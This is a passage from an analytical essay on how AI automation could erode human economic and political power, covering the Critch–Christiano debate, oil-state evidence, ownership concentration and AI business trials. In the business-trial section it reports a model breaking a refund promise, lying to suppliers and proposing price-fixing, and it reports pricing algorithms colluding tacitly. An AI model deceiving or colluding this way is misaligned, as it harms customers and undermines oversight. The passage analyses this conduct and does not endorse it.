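or about 37 percent. Grey and Segerie imagine a purchasing system that makes a decision every few seconds. At one decision every five seconds, it would reach 10,000 in about 14 hours, long before the next board meeting.

This calculation assumes that the errors all push in the same direction, compound, and are never corrected. If the errors were random, many would cancel out. If people reviewed the system after every 100 decisions and fully restored its alignment, alignment would never fall below 0.9999^100, or about 99 percent. Regular review therefore matters much more than making each decision perfect. This is why it is so important in Critch's story that boards give up their meetings.

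Nobody can measure alignment on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 37 percent figure is an illustration, not a forecast. It is also unclear how much alignment a company could lose before it became dangerous. A pump company that is 37 percent aligned might only make poor pumps, or it might poison a river.

One commenter suggested that the dispute depends partly on how hard these reviews are. If a small team can check a system in a couple of days, a company that skips the check has a bargaining problem, and requiring everyone to check would solve it. If checking a system takes as much effort as building it, the rule would be very burdensome, and better alignment methods would help more.

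### The cost of keeping human values

Critch feared that companies that pursue only growth would outcompete companies that also spend money on people. Christiano replied that the growth-only companies would win very slowly, because keeping people safe and comfortable would cost only a small part of a rich automated economy's output.

He gave an example in which the average owner saves and reinvests 99 percent of income, while another owner saves 95 percent and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that the second owner's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If each owner's wealth grows at a rate proportional to their saving rate, the second owner's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so their share falls by only about 31 percent.

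The result is very different for an owner who saves at the present world rate, which Christiano put at about 25 percent. The same calculation then gives a factor of 10,000^(0.25/0.99), or about 10. The owner becomes ten times richer, but their share of the economy falls to a thousandth of what it was. Such people would be comfortable but have almost no economic influence, so their disempowerment would be relative rather than absolute. They could avoid most of the decline in their share by saving more. Taxes on fast-growing companies would also slow the decline, as Christiano noted, unless countries cut those taxes to attract the companies.

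These figures cover only people who own something at the start, and they depend on everyone's property staying safe. Christiano thought war and theft would shift wealth much faster than differences in saving would.

Critch answered that growth-seeking groups would gain from imitation as well as saving. Suppose two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group inside one of them cares only about efficiency. The group's companies do well, the rival culture copies them to keep up, and each culture ends up with a powerful group that does not care about human survival. These two groups might then cooperate more easily than the two cultures can, because they share a simple goal.

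Christiano asked for a concrete example of such cooperation and did not find the answers convincing. If American and Chinese manufacturers shared their inventions freely, each would lose money to competitors that sold theirs. Competition would therefore work against the cooperation that Critch's argument depends on. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less when both would gain, but ordinary companies can make such deals too.

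Carl Shulman, another participant, doubted that governments would let the process finish. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of output a year and China more than $14 trillion, so a small number of governments could force a slowdown. Governments had regulated companies and invaded countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and he expected them to act if their AI advisers were honest about the danger. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance of extinction this century from cultures racing to give up control of their technology, compared with at most about 3 percent for a single power taking over the world. Both estimates are personal judgements rather than results from a model.

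Christiano has the stronger argument about shareholders, because it is hard to explain why owners would starve if their companies' AI systems understood the danger and wanted to prevent it. But his argument does not apply to people who own no shares, and it offers little reassurance if alignment turns out to be difficult. He expected many customers to be satisfied with misaligned systems that pleased the board and passed the best available audits. Rohin Shah, who summarised the debate for a newsletter on alignment, concluded that the story would stop being plausible if people solved either of the two failures, and Critch agreed.

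Christiano shares Critch's worry about the end state. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared it to creating a collective system much more powerful than humans and then depending on it completely. People would have no alternative to the system, and it could stop them from undoing the changes. By then, almost all of those "doing anything in the world" would be machines that did not want the changes undone.

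### What happened when AI systems ran businesses

Researchers have begun to test whether AI can run a company. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose products, set prices, searched for suppliers and dealt with customers by text message, while people restocked the shelves.

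The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, gave discounts when customers pressed for them, and for a time directed payments to an account that did not exist.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, in which it switched to newer models, gave them better tools for tracking stock and costs, and added another AI system as chief executive. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Procedures, such as making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, helped more than the chief executive, which approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

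Extra checks made this shop more profitable, whereas Critch expected checks to slow companies down and lose them business. The checks helped because the model still made many mistakes, and each mistake cost the shop more than the time needed to prevent it. They would add less profit if the model were more reliable.

Andon Labs also runs simulated businesses, so it can repeat the same test with different models. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model starts with $500 and a vending machine, pays a fee of $2 a day, and must order stock and set prices over many months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 in cash and goods at the end of its five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But it lost money in its worst run, which ended with $476. One model tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime, and in some runs models misread a delivery date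 and never recovered.

A later version of the test runs for one simulated year. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 ended the year with an average of about $8,000, a record at the time. The instructions told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send the money. It lied to suppliers about what their competitors charged. In a version with several competing machines, it proposed that they all charge the same prices and celebrated when its rivals raised theirs.

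The model had a measurable target and pursued it in ways that hurt customers, much as Christiano predicted. However, Andon Labs saw signs that the model had identified the test as a simulation, and it might have treated real customers better. Running a vending machine is also far simpler than running a steelworks, so the test provides very little evidence about whether automated companies could do without people, though it does provide evidence about how an AI manager might treat them.

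### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Pricing is one of the few business decisions that companies have already handed to software on a large scale, and economists have studied the results. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) describes an experiment in which two simple learning programs competed in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, and each chose from 15 prices using a record of only the previous round. Each started with no information about the market and learned by trial and error which prices earned the most.

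The economists measured profits on a scale from 0 percent, which is what companies earn under full competition, to 100 percent, which is what a monopoly would earn. The programs typically reached between 70 and 90 percent. They had learned to punish each other for price cuts: when the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other did the same, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. The effect weakened with more competitors, but profits were still above 50 percent with four programs. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, far too many for most real markets.

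Language models need less practice to arrive at high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. The models settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to cooperate. Small changes to the instructions changed how high the prices went considerably.

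Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu did not know which stations used it, so in their 2020 working paper *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices. In areas with two stations, profit margins rose by about 28 percent if both appeared to have adopted the software, but did not change if only one had. The rise took about a year to appear, which fits the idea that the programs were learning from each other.

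These studies support the part of the production web story in which automated companies reach an arrangement that harms customers without any human planning it. Regulators may have trouble proving such an arrangement because there are no messages or meetings to find. The studies also count against Critch's assumption that competition will be so fierce that no company can afford to keep people involved, because companies that have learned to keep prices high are under less pressure and could easily pay for human supervision. In the German case, the profits still went to the owners of the petrol stations, which is consistent with Christiano's argument.

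### The "normal technology" objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that companies will have good reasons to keep people in control. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work. Companies will similarly have to rebuild their routines around AI, they argue, which gives managers, insurers and lawmakers time to respond.

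Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control an AI system without approving its every decision. A company can limit which accounts the system may use, set a maximum for each purchase, audit a sample of decisions and install automatic shut-offs. The pump company's software could place hundreds of steel orders an hour within a fixed budget, and a manager would need to review only the unusual ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of supervision.

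They think the market will reward caution in using AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive errors. Their example is self-driving cars, where companies with weaker safety records fell behind or left the business. Governments can require caution where the market does not reward it, as they do for food, cars and aircraft.

In Grey and Segerie's version of the production web, a chief executive who insists on human approval needs hours to close deals that her competitors close in minutes, and her shareholders revolt when profits fall behind. Companies keep their rules about human supervision but stop following them. Automated companies leave countries that require supervision by law and move to places that do not.

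This reply works against a rule that people must approve each deal. It is weaker against budgets, samples and shut-offs, which hardly slow a company down. But a spending limit would not have stopped the petrol stations from raising their margins, and an audit of individual decisions would probably have missed the increase, since each price looked reasonable on its own. Market pressure discourages companies from deploying self-driving cars that crash, because everybody can see the crashes, but it doesn't discourage them from using software that makes more money in a way nobody notices.

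The two sides predict different outcomes over the next several years for companies that use AI heavily. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, companies with strong supervision should have fewer costly failures and gain customers from the rest. Grey and Segerie's argument implies instead that the share of decisions people review will keep falling, even in companies whose written rules have not changed, and that the companies that review the least will grow the fastest.

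## How people could lose their economic bargaining power

People who own no shares in automated companies would have no claim on the proceeds, even if the software served its shareholders faithfully. Today, most of these people have influence because companies and governments need their work. When the pump factory's staff strike, the owners lose money every day, and the government loses the taxes the staff would have paid. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that automation could gradually remove this influence, without any AI system rebelling, until people could no longer command resources or affect what happens to them.

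### The argument, premise by premise

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want. They accept that all three also do harm, and they do not think the benefits are automatic.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two things that keep economies and governments serving people. First, people steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Second, economies and governments need human labour and thought. A government that wants tax revenue has to keep its workers healthy and educated whether or not it cares about them, and a dictator needs police officers who will follow his orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because no society has ever existed without it.

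The third premise is that automation removes the need for people and also weakens their deliberate influence. A strike achieves nothing if machines can do the strikers' jobs, and a boycott achieves little once wages have shrunk and the boycotters have little to spend. These would be large changes, because workers receive about 60 percent of American output and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. People would still have the vote, but if ministers rely on AI systems to draft, interpret and enforce laws, they may find it hard to carry out what voters chose.

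AI systems could also pursue harmful incentives more effectively than people do, much as Christiano feared they would pursue measurable targets. Because economies, governments and cultures affect one another, trouble in one could spread to the others. If all three drifted far enough in the same direction, people would lose their influence and might eventually be unable to feed themselves.

History only partly supports the argument's central claim, that governments serve people because they need them. Rulers depended on peasants and slaves for thousands of years and gave them very little in return. But Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they relied on citizens for taxes, labour and military service. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments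 invested in education. These cases suggest that obedience alone gives people little power, and that they gain it when a state needs their skills and willing cooperation, which advanced AI would replace.

### How safeguards could weaken one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies, governments and public opinion can influence each other in harmful ways, even though people usually expect governments to restrain companies and public opinion to restrain governments. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their money to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking.

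Even a well-meant remedy for lost wages could leave people with little bargaining power over their government. Suppose the government taxes automated companies and pays the pump factory's former workers a monthly benefit. The workers can now buy food, but they depend for their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If it stops listening to them, they have no economic leverage to put pressure on it.

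Culture has had its own safeguard because ideas depended on people to believe them and pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, spread and read most of the world's text, an idea could spread widely even while harming people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

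Governments could regulate such content, but they would then have more power over what voters believe. Giving voters more direct control over the government would make it more vulnerable to changes in the culture. Safeguards might still work despite these difficulties. Many governments eventually restricted tobacco despite the industry's money, but they were acting for citizens who still had jobs, paid taxes and could strike.

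### Why people would hand over the work

This outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. Kulveit and colleagues describe several incentives for companies to adopt AI, including the competitive pressure that also drives the production web. AI is also easier to scale, since training an engineer takes years, while a company can copy a capable AI system for the cost of the computing power. Regulation adds to the incentive because employers must observe minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions for workers, but not for software.

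The remaining incentive to replace workers with AI takes effect before AI can do their jobs. If people expect AI to be good at translating documents within five years, fewer students will train as translators, and translation agencies will stop teaching beginners. The resulting shortage of good translators gives customers another reason to use AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

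Governments have similar reasons to automate. They compete with foreign rivals, and software can handle paperwork faster and more consistently than officials. Officials can also refuse orders or build up their own power, which makes controllable software attractive to a ruler.

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes how those in charge might experience this. A company's board might try to overrule its AI system and see the share price collapse because the system had the better strategy. Officials might find that they do not understand the software behind public services well enough to change it.

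### Comfortable or destitute

Relative disempowerment could look like success. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that grows quickly while labour's share of income falls towards zero. People live well on investments or government payments, but machines make more and more of the decisions, and almost all activity might eventually serve purposes unrelated to people. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an enormous loss even if nobody becomes poorer.

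People could become poorer in absolute terms, even in a rich economy, if AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy or stop maintaining supply chains that only people use. Some things could still be very cheap, so a person might have unlimited entertainment from AI characters but be unable to afford enough food.

Estimates of the danger differ widely. In 2021, Critch put the risk of extinction from this kind of process at 10 percent or more. In 2024, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he put it at about 50 percent. 80,000 Hours is "very uncertain" about how likely the various scenarios are. Neither judgement is based on data about automated economies, because no such data exist.

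### The intelligence curse

Oil-dependent countries are a rough historical comparison, because their governments can raise money without needing much work from their citizens. Drago and Laine (2025) base their argument in *The Intelligence Curse* on this comparison. They expect that once AI can do most work, companies and governments will gain more by investing in AI than in people, and will invest accordingly.

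A government that relies on taxes from many industries has reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts, because productive citizens pay more tax. Software companies have similarly offered large salaries, free meals and laundry because they badly needed engineers. A government that relies on oil needs only enough investment to extract and ship the oil. Economists and political scientists call the harm that such wealth can do the "resource curse", and they call countries that rely on it rentier states.

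Drago and Laine think the curse would be stronger with AI. Oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, and they have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out. AI would keep improving, and with robots it could eventually replace the officials and soldiers too. It would also make ability easier to buy. An investor today has to find an outstanding engineer and persuade her to take the job, and she can refuse or start a rival company. With AI, anyone who could afford the computing power could have as many copies of such an engineer as they liked.

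The shift from bronze to iron weapons gives some support to the idea that technology shifts power in this way. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men. Drago and Laine cite research that found power then became less concentrated and inequality fell.

But rulers with similar resource wealth can treat their people differently. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources, and a single autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s onwards. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine use, explain such differences by the threats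 rulers face, arguing that those who feared a revolt provided public services to win support. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people after AGI, because surveillance and armed drones could make revolts hopeless.

### A state budget with and without workers

A simple hypothetical budget shows how a government's dependence on workers could change. In this example, the government taxes wages and capital income both at 30 percent, and automation makes the economy ten times larger while the labour share falls from 60 percent to 5 percent.

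| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 |
| Tax from workers | 18 | 15 |
| Tax from capital | 12 | 285 |
| Workers' share of revenue | 60% | 5% |
| Tax rate on capital that would replace the workers' tax | 75% | 31.6% |

After automation, workers pay almost as much tax as before, but the government hardly needs it. Before automation, the government would have had to raise the tax on capital from 30 percent to 75 percent to replace workers' taxes. Afterwards, an increase of less than two percentage points would be enough. The government initially depended on workers even more than the table shows, because the factories would have earned little without them.

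If a government raised most of its revenue by taxing capital, neglecting workers would cost it much less money. Workers would not necessarily lose their vote, because democracies do not allocate votes by tax payments, and people who pay little tax can still vote a government out. Workers may also own some of the capital through their pension funds, in which case part of the capital tax would come from them.

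Oil states also differ from this example in who receives the money first. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) defines a rentier state as one in which foreigners pay for the resource and the money goes directly to the government. If private companies own the AI systems, the government has to collect its share from them. The companies could threaten to leave or stop investing, so they might gain the bargaining power that workers had lost.

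Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Saudi Arabia's government gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. There is little precedent for a rich democracy in which the corporate tax share has risen most of the way to 75 percent.

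### Evidence from oil states

The political half of the resource curse has fairly strong support. Ross studied 114 countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960 or when they became independent after that year. None with a high income from oil and gas has successfully become democratic since. A statistical review he cites combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy.

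*More Oil, Less Democracy* (Tsui, 2011) estimated oil's effect on democracy using differences in when countries discovered oil and how much they found. Simply comparing oil-rich countries with others would not isolate this effect, because they may differ in many other ways. A discovery of 100 billion barrels, roughly the amount Iraq started with, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend three decades later. If the effect is proportional, a discovery of 10 billion barrels would lower the score by only about 2 points. The estimates were less precise when Tsui measured oil per person.

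The average effect covers both democracies and non-democracies, but the effect differed between them. In a guest post about the research, Naked Capitalism's *More oil, less democracy* (2011), Tsui put it at about 15 points for countries that were not democratic when they found the oil, about the gap between Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. Democracies saw essentially no effect.

Losing oil income also seems to make countries more democratic. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, from the Center for Global Development, covers 36 countries whose production fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend. This is good evidence that oil income affects democracy, but it offers only limited reassurance about AI, because a government's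 income from AI would not depend on a deposit that runs out.

Some researchers dispute the link between oil and autocracy. Ross describes a 2011 study in which Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with its own past, going as far back as 1800, and found that the link disappeared or even reversed. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that foreign companies had taken most of the profits until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. When they allowed oil's effect to differ after 1980, the link returned, even in Haber and Menaldo's data. Ross was defending his own earlier findings, but the explanation fits the theory, because oil money should free a government from depending on its citizens only once the government receives it.

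Another objection is that oil also makes countries richer, which may help democracy and offset the harm. Ross reports studies on both sides.

Researchers know less about why oil has this effect. The most common explanation is that people who pay taxes demand something in return. Ross describes a field experiment in Blora, Indonesia, in which a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor officials more, while a "windfall" treatment did not. A survey in 15 African countries found that, where resource income had risen, people who thought tax enforcement was weaker also showed less demand for democracy. If these results carry over, people living on government payments from AI profits might watch their governments less closely than taxpayers do. However, the statistical support for the tax explanation across countries is fragile.

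The evidence of economic harm is much weaker. Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2016), in *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, reviewed 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40 percent of the studies found that natural resources slowed growth, another 40 percent found no effect and 20 percent found a benefit. After adjusting for differences in method and for journals' preference for striking results, they found weak overall support for the resource curse. *The Paradox of Plenty*, a review of 1,419 estimates from 69 studies, found a mild effect only in developing countries. These findings are only weak evidence against the intelligence curse, which predicts that people will lose influence even in an economy that grows very fast.

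### Norway and other democracies

Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and is among the world's richest and most democratic countries. It put the income into a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen. According to Drago and Laine, this worked because Norway already had a stable democracy and a capable, honest civil service when it found the oil. They warn that few countries could copy Norway quickly.

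Norway is good evidence that a democracy can receive a large income without much help from its workers and still serve them. A study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic avoided this harm. Ross is more cautious, because there are few oil-rich democracies to study and some research suggests that oil can contribute to their collapse in poorer countries.

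However, every oil-rich democracy has still depended on its people. Norway still raises most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs nurses, teachers, soldiers and engineers. Its experience is therefore a much better guide to a country where AI companies pay a third of the taxes than to one where they pay 95 percent and machines do all the work.

The clearest finding about oil is that it makes autocracies harder to change. This suggests that automation would be most likely to affect people who already live under authoritarian governments, by removing one of their main chances of gaining power. There is much weaker evidence that voters in established democracies would lose the power they have.

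### Would rich countries abandon people who cannot work?

Rich countries have long spent heavily on people who are too old or too disabled to work, so they do not support only the people whose labor they need.

This is a serious objection to the idea that governments would let people starve. Some of the oil evidence supports the objection too. Ross cites research which found that autocracies with more non-tax income spent more on social programmes. An automated economy would also be much richer, so supporting everyone would take a smaller share of its output.

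Pensioners, who are supported without working, have allies that an entire population out of work would lack. Working voters have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and today's pensioners paid taxes for decades. People could also receive generous payments and still be relatively disempowered, because they might have no say in how large the payments are. Drago and Laine argue that an arrangement in which people have no power is unlikely to stay safe in the long run. Rulers who bought off the population when threatened could stop paying once the threat had gone.

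### Could voters act in time?

Voters would have years to respond while they still had their votes and jobs. They could tax automated companies or reserve certain decisions for people. 80,000 Hours also notes that advanced AI systems might help people deal with the problem, if the systems did what people wanted.

Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before automation is complete, much as Trammell expected. If the real economy behaved like this, most voters would be getting richer until just before they lost their bargaining power, and a politician who warned them would seem wrong.

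International competition also makes AI hard to restrict, since a country that restricted it could fall behind its rivals, as Binder argued. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see such limits mainly as a way to gain time, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. This may be too pessimistic about democracies, which often adopt costly rules before a harm has fully occurred, but competition means that voters in a small country could not solve the problem alone.

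### Comparative advantage

The principle of comparative advantage gives economists a standard reason to expect people to keep working even if machines are better at everything. A machine that is busy with one task cannot do another, so it is still worth giving people the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest.

Suppose a robot at a pump factory can assemble 10 pumps or pack 100 in an hour, while a person can assemble 1 or pack 50. The robot is better at both tasks, but when the person packs for an hour, the robot has an extra half hour to assemble 5 more pumps, so the factory gains by using the person as well as the robot.

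The example also sets a limit on the person's pay. An hour of the person's packing saves half an hour of robot time, so the factory will pay no more than half the hourly cost of a robot. If robots are scarce and rent for $60 an hour, the person can earn up to $30 an hour. If Binder's $30,000 robot runs continuously for three years, it costs about $1.14 an hour, excluding power and repairs, and the person can earn at most 57 cents an hour.

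Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that there is some useful work for people to do, but not that it pays enough to live on. Wages could be high while robots and computing power were scarce, but would fall as machines became cheaper to build. Kulveit and colleagues summarise work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who add that basic necessities could become more expensive at the same time if machines multiplied and competed for the same resources. Whether someone could live on a wage of 57 cents would then depend on the price of food, which could rise if farmland had other uses.

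People might escape this limit by selling something that a machine cannot supply. Many parents want a human teacher for their children, and as Trammell pointed out, wages could be very high in any important work that still needed people. Drago and Laine answer that somebody has to pay for schools, and governments would have less reason to do so once educated workers brought in no revenue. Their answer is incomplete, because families with investments or public benefits could still pay the teacher. Her income would then come indirectly from capital, and would be only as secure as her customers' claims to income from that capital.

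### What labour-market data show so far

Kulveit and colleagues put the labour share in the United States at about 60 percent, far above 5 percent, and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century. Trammell puts the recent capital share in American non-farm business at 44 percent, which implies a labour share of about 56 percent there. On the assumptions of the budget above, a fall from 60 to 56 percent would reduce the workers' part of state revenue by four percentage points. In July 2026, the Stanford lab counted the rising capital share as a sign of transformation, but the rise began before modern AI.

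Jobs that AI can largely do, such as programming, should show an effect before the whole economy does. Researchers at the leading AI companies now write little of their own code, but the companies still employ them. This is to be expected at an early stage, whether or not people eventually run out of tasks that machines cannot do. If people keep moving to such tasks, employment and pay should hold up for decades. In the model that Kulveit and colleagues describe, employment and pay hold up only until the tasks run out.

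## How ownership could become ever more concentrated

If wages no longer supported people, most would have to live on what they own or on what owners and governments chose to give them. In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that ownership would then become more and more unequal. Piketty claimed that wealth concentrates from one generation to the next, and they expect this to come true after full automation.

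### Why accumulation has corrected itself

Rich people tend to save a larger part of their income than poor people, and large fortunes often earn higher returns. From 1980 to 2010, for example, the biggest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. These two advantages alone would give the rich an ever larger share of all wealth.

Trammell and Patel use the example of a desert where a few people own all the wells to explain what has held back the concentration of ownership. Suppose each owner sells 100 barrels of water a day at $10 and earns $1,000. If every owner digs a second well, each has 200 barrels to sell, but people are less thirsty, so the price might fall to $4. Each owner then earns $800, and everyone else gets twice as much water for less money.

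So far, capital has needed workers to use it, so its accumulation has not driven growth in inequality, though inequality could still grow for other reasons.

Full automation would end this correction, because an owner who saved more would get richer without raising anybody's wages.

### How differences in saving and returns compound

Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and both earn 30 percent a year. One reinvests 90 percent of the return and the other reinvests 50 percent, so their fortunes grow by 27 and 15 percent a year. After 20 years, the ratio between them is

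(1.27 / 1.15)^20 ≈ 7.3

The first owner is about 119 times as rich as at the start, and the second about 16 times. The second owner's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to 12 percent, and after 46 years it would be 1 percent. She has hardly suffered materially, and for the first 16 years she even spends more each year than the first owner, but she loses influence over what the economy builds.

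High returns make ownership concentrate quickly. If both owners earned 5 percent a year and kept the same habits, the first would be only 1.5 times as rich as the second after 20 years, and would take about a century to become seven times as rich.

Differences in returns compound in the same way. If both owners reinvest 90 percent, but one earns 35 percent a year and the other 30 percent, the first has twice as much after 20 years. Trammell and Patel expect such differences to last because some investments are open only to wealthy people. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today.

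The usual explanation for this rise is that more of a company's value now lies in its technology, which outsiders find hard to judge. A large investor can pay experts to examine the company, while a small one has to guess and so offers less for a share. Companies also have less reason to list their shares if most people have little money to invest. AI could reverse the trend by making companies easier to value or by pooling small savings cheaply, so it is uncertain how large the gap in returns will be.

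New companies have also helped to break up old fortunes, because founders and early employees receive some of the gains that would otherwise go to established investors. That would stop if the entrepreneurs were AI systems that somebody already owned.

Attitudes to risk would also affect how concentrated ownership becomes. If a bet doubles the stake 60 percent of the time and loses it 40 percent of the time, someone who stakes everything each round will almost certainly go broke. Staking half each time shrinks a typical fortune by about 3 percent a round, even though the bet is favourable. Staking a fifth makes it grow by about 2 percent a round, the fastest growth possible. Choosing the stake that gives the fastest growth is called the Kelly rule. If everyone saved equally and had the same opportunities, people who invested roughly by this rule would eventually own almost everything.

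### Who owns capital now

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. They originally gave 0.83 for wealth, citing a report that is no longer online, so the exact figure is uncertain. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

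Shares in listed companies are even more concentrated. Of the shares that American households own, the wealthiest 1 percent hold 54 percent, the next 9 percent hold 39 percent, and the poorer half holds 1 percent. That implies a Gini coefficient of at least about 0.9, and probably much higher, because holdings within the top 1 percent are also very unequal.

If all income came from capital and everybody owned the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. Trammell and Patel expect it to become more unequal than that, because homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots, chips or energy. They think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa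 in 2014.

Listed companies own much of the hardware behind AI. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design chips, while Google, Microsoft and Meta run large data centres. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy their shares, but far fewer people may control a company than own it. In a June 2026 interview, Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg, as Meta's controlling shareholder, could have the company pay out its profits but prefers to let it build more data centres.

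The companies that develop the models have been harder to buy into. When Trammell and Patel wrote their essay, Americans could not put retirement savings directly into Elon Musk's company xAI, though the sultan of Oman could invest in it. Two large share listings have since made such investments easier. When the rocket and AI company SpaceX went public, individuals bought a record $118 million of its shares, net of sales, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO country-wise broker list across markets*. Anthropic followed on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic, Claude Maker, Goes Public After Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds at $81.34 billion and the company's value at about $1.5 trillion.

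By these figures, Anthropic sold only about 5 percent of the company to the public. It planned to offer up to a fifth of those shares to individuals, whereas large American listings typically offer them 5 to 10 percent, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO*. If individuals received the full fifth, they got about 1 percent of the company, worth roughly $16 billion at the offer price. A group of companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought $26 billion of shares in a separate sale. Existing investors, employees and founders keep most of the rest, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Is Reserving Up to 20% of Its IPO for Retail Investors* (2026).

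Much of Anthropic's growth came before its shares were listed. It reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times its revenue a year earlier, when it was still unlisted. People who missed the offering could buy shares on the first day, but trading opened 34 percent above the offer price. The offering for individuals covered the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and a number of European countries, but not India, according to Financial Express.

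Selling shares to individuals can also benefit existing owners. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*, quotes an analyst who calls such buyers' money "less sensitive to price".

The listings have therefore let many more people own part of an AI company, but so far they have done little to change who owns most of it. Savers also hold some AI shares indirectly, through pension funds and listed companies such as Google. This helps people who have savings, but not the 42 percent of Americans who owned no shares at all in 2022.

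### Countries that import their AI

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. They had many workers who produced little because they lacked good equipment, so imported machines and methods raised output quickly. If machines no longer needed workers, this advantage would disappear, and each country's income would depend mainly on how much capital it already had.

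Oil, metals or sunny land might help some poor countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poorer countries, including about half of South Africa's. Trammell and Patel therefore expect most poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones.

Rich countries could also lose ownership of their companies if they import their AI. Leonard Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, simulated this in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (June 2026). He models a country such as the United Kingdom with 2,000 households, whose companies pay a foreign firm for AI. The firm charges more than its computing costs. This extra profit, or rent, comes to about 13 percent of the country's output every year, and the firm uses it to buy shares in the country's companies.

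If a country's capital is worth three times its annual output, 13 percent of output can buy more than 4 percent of that capital each year. In the simulation, foreign ownership rises towards 70 percent. The result depends heavily on how the owner uses the money and how large the rent becomes.

| What happens to the AI rent | Foreign share of the country's capital |
|---|---|
| The foreign owner reinvests all of it in the country | about 70% |
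| The foreign owner takes all of it home as goods | 0% |
| The owner gains pricing power, and the rent rises to about a quarter of output | 82% |
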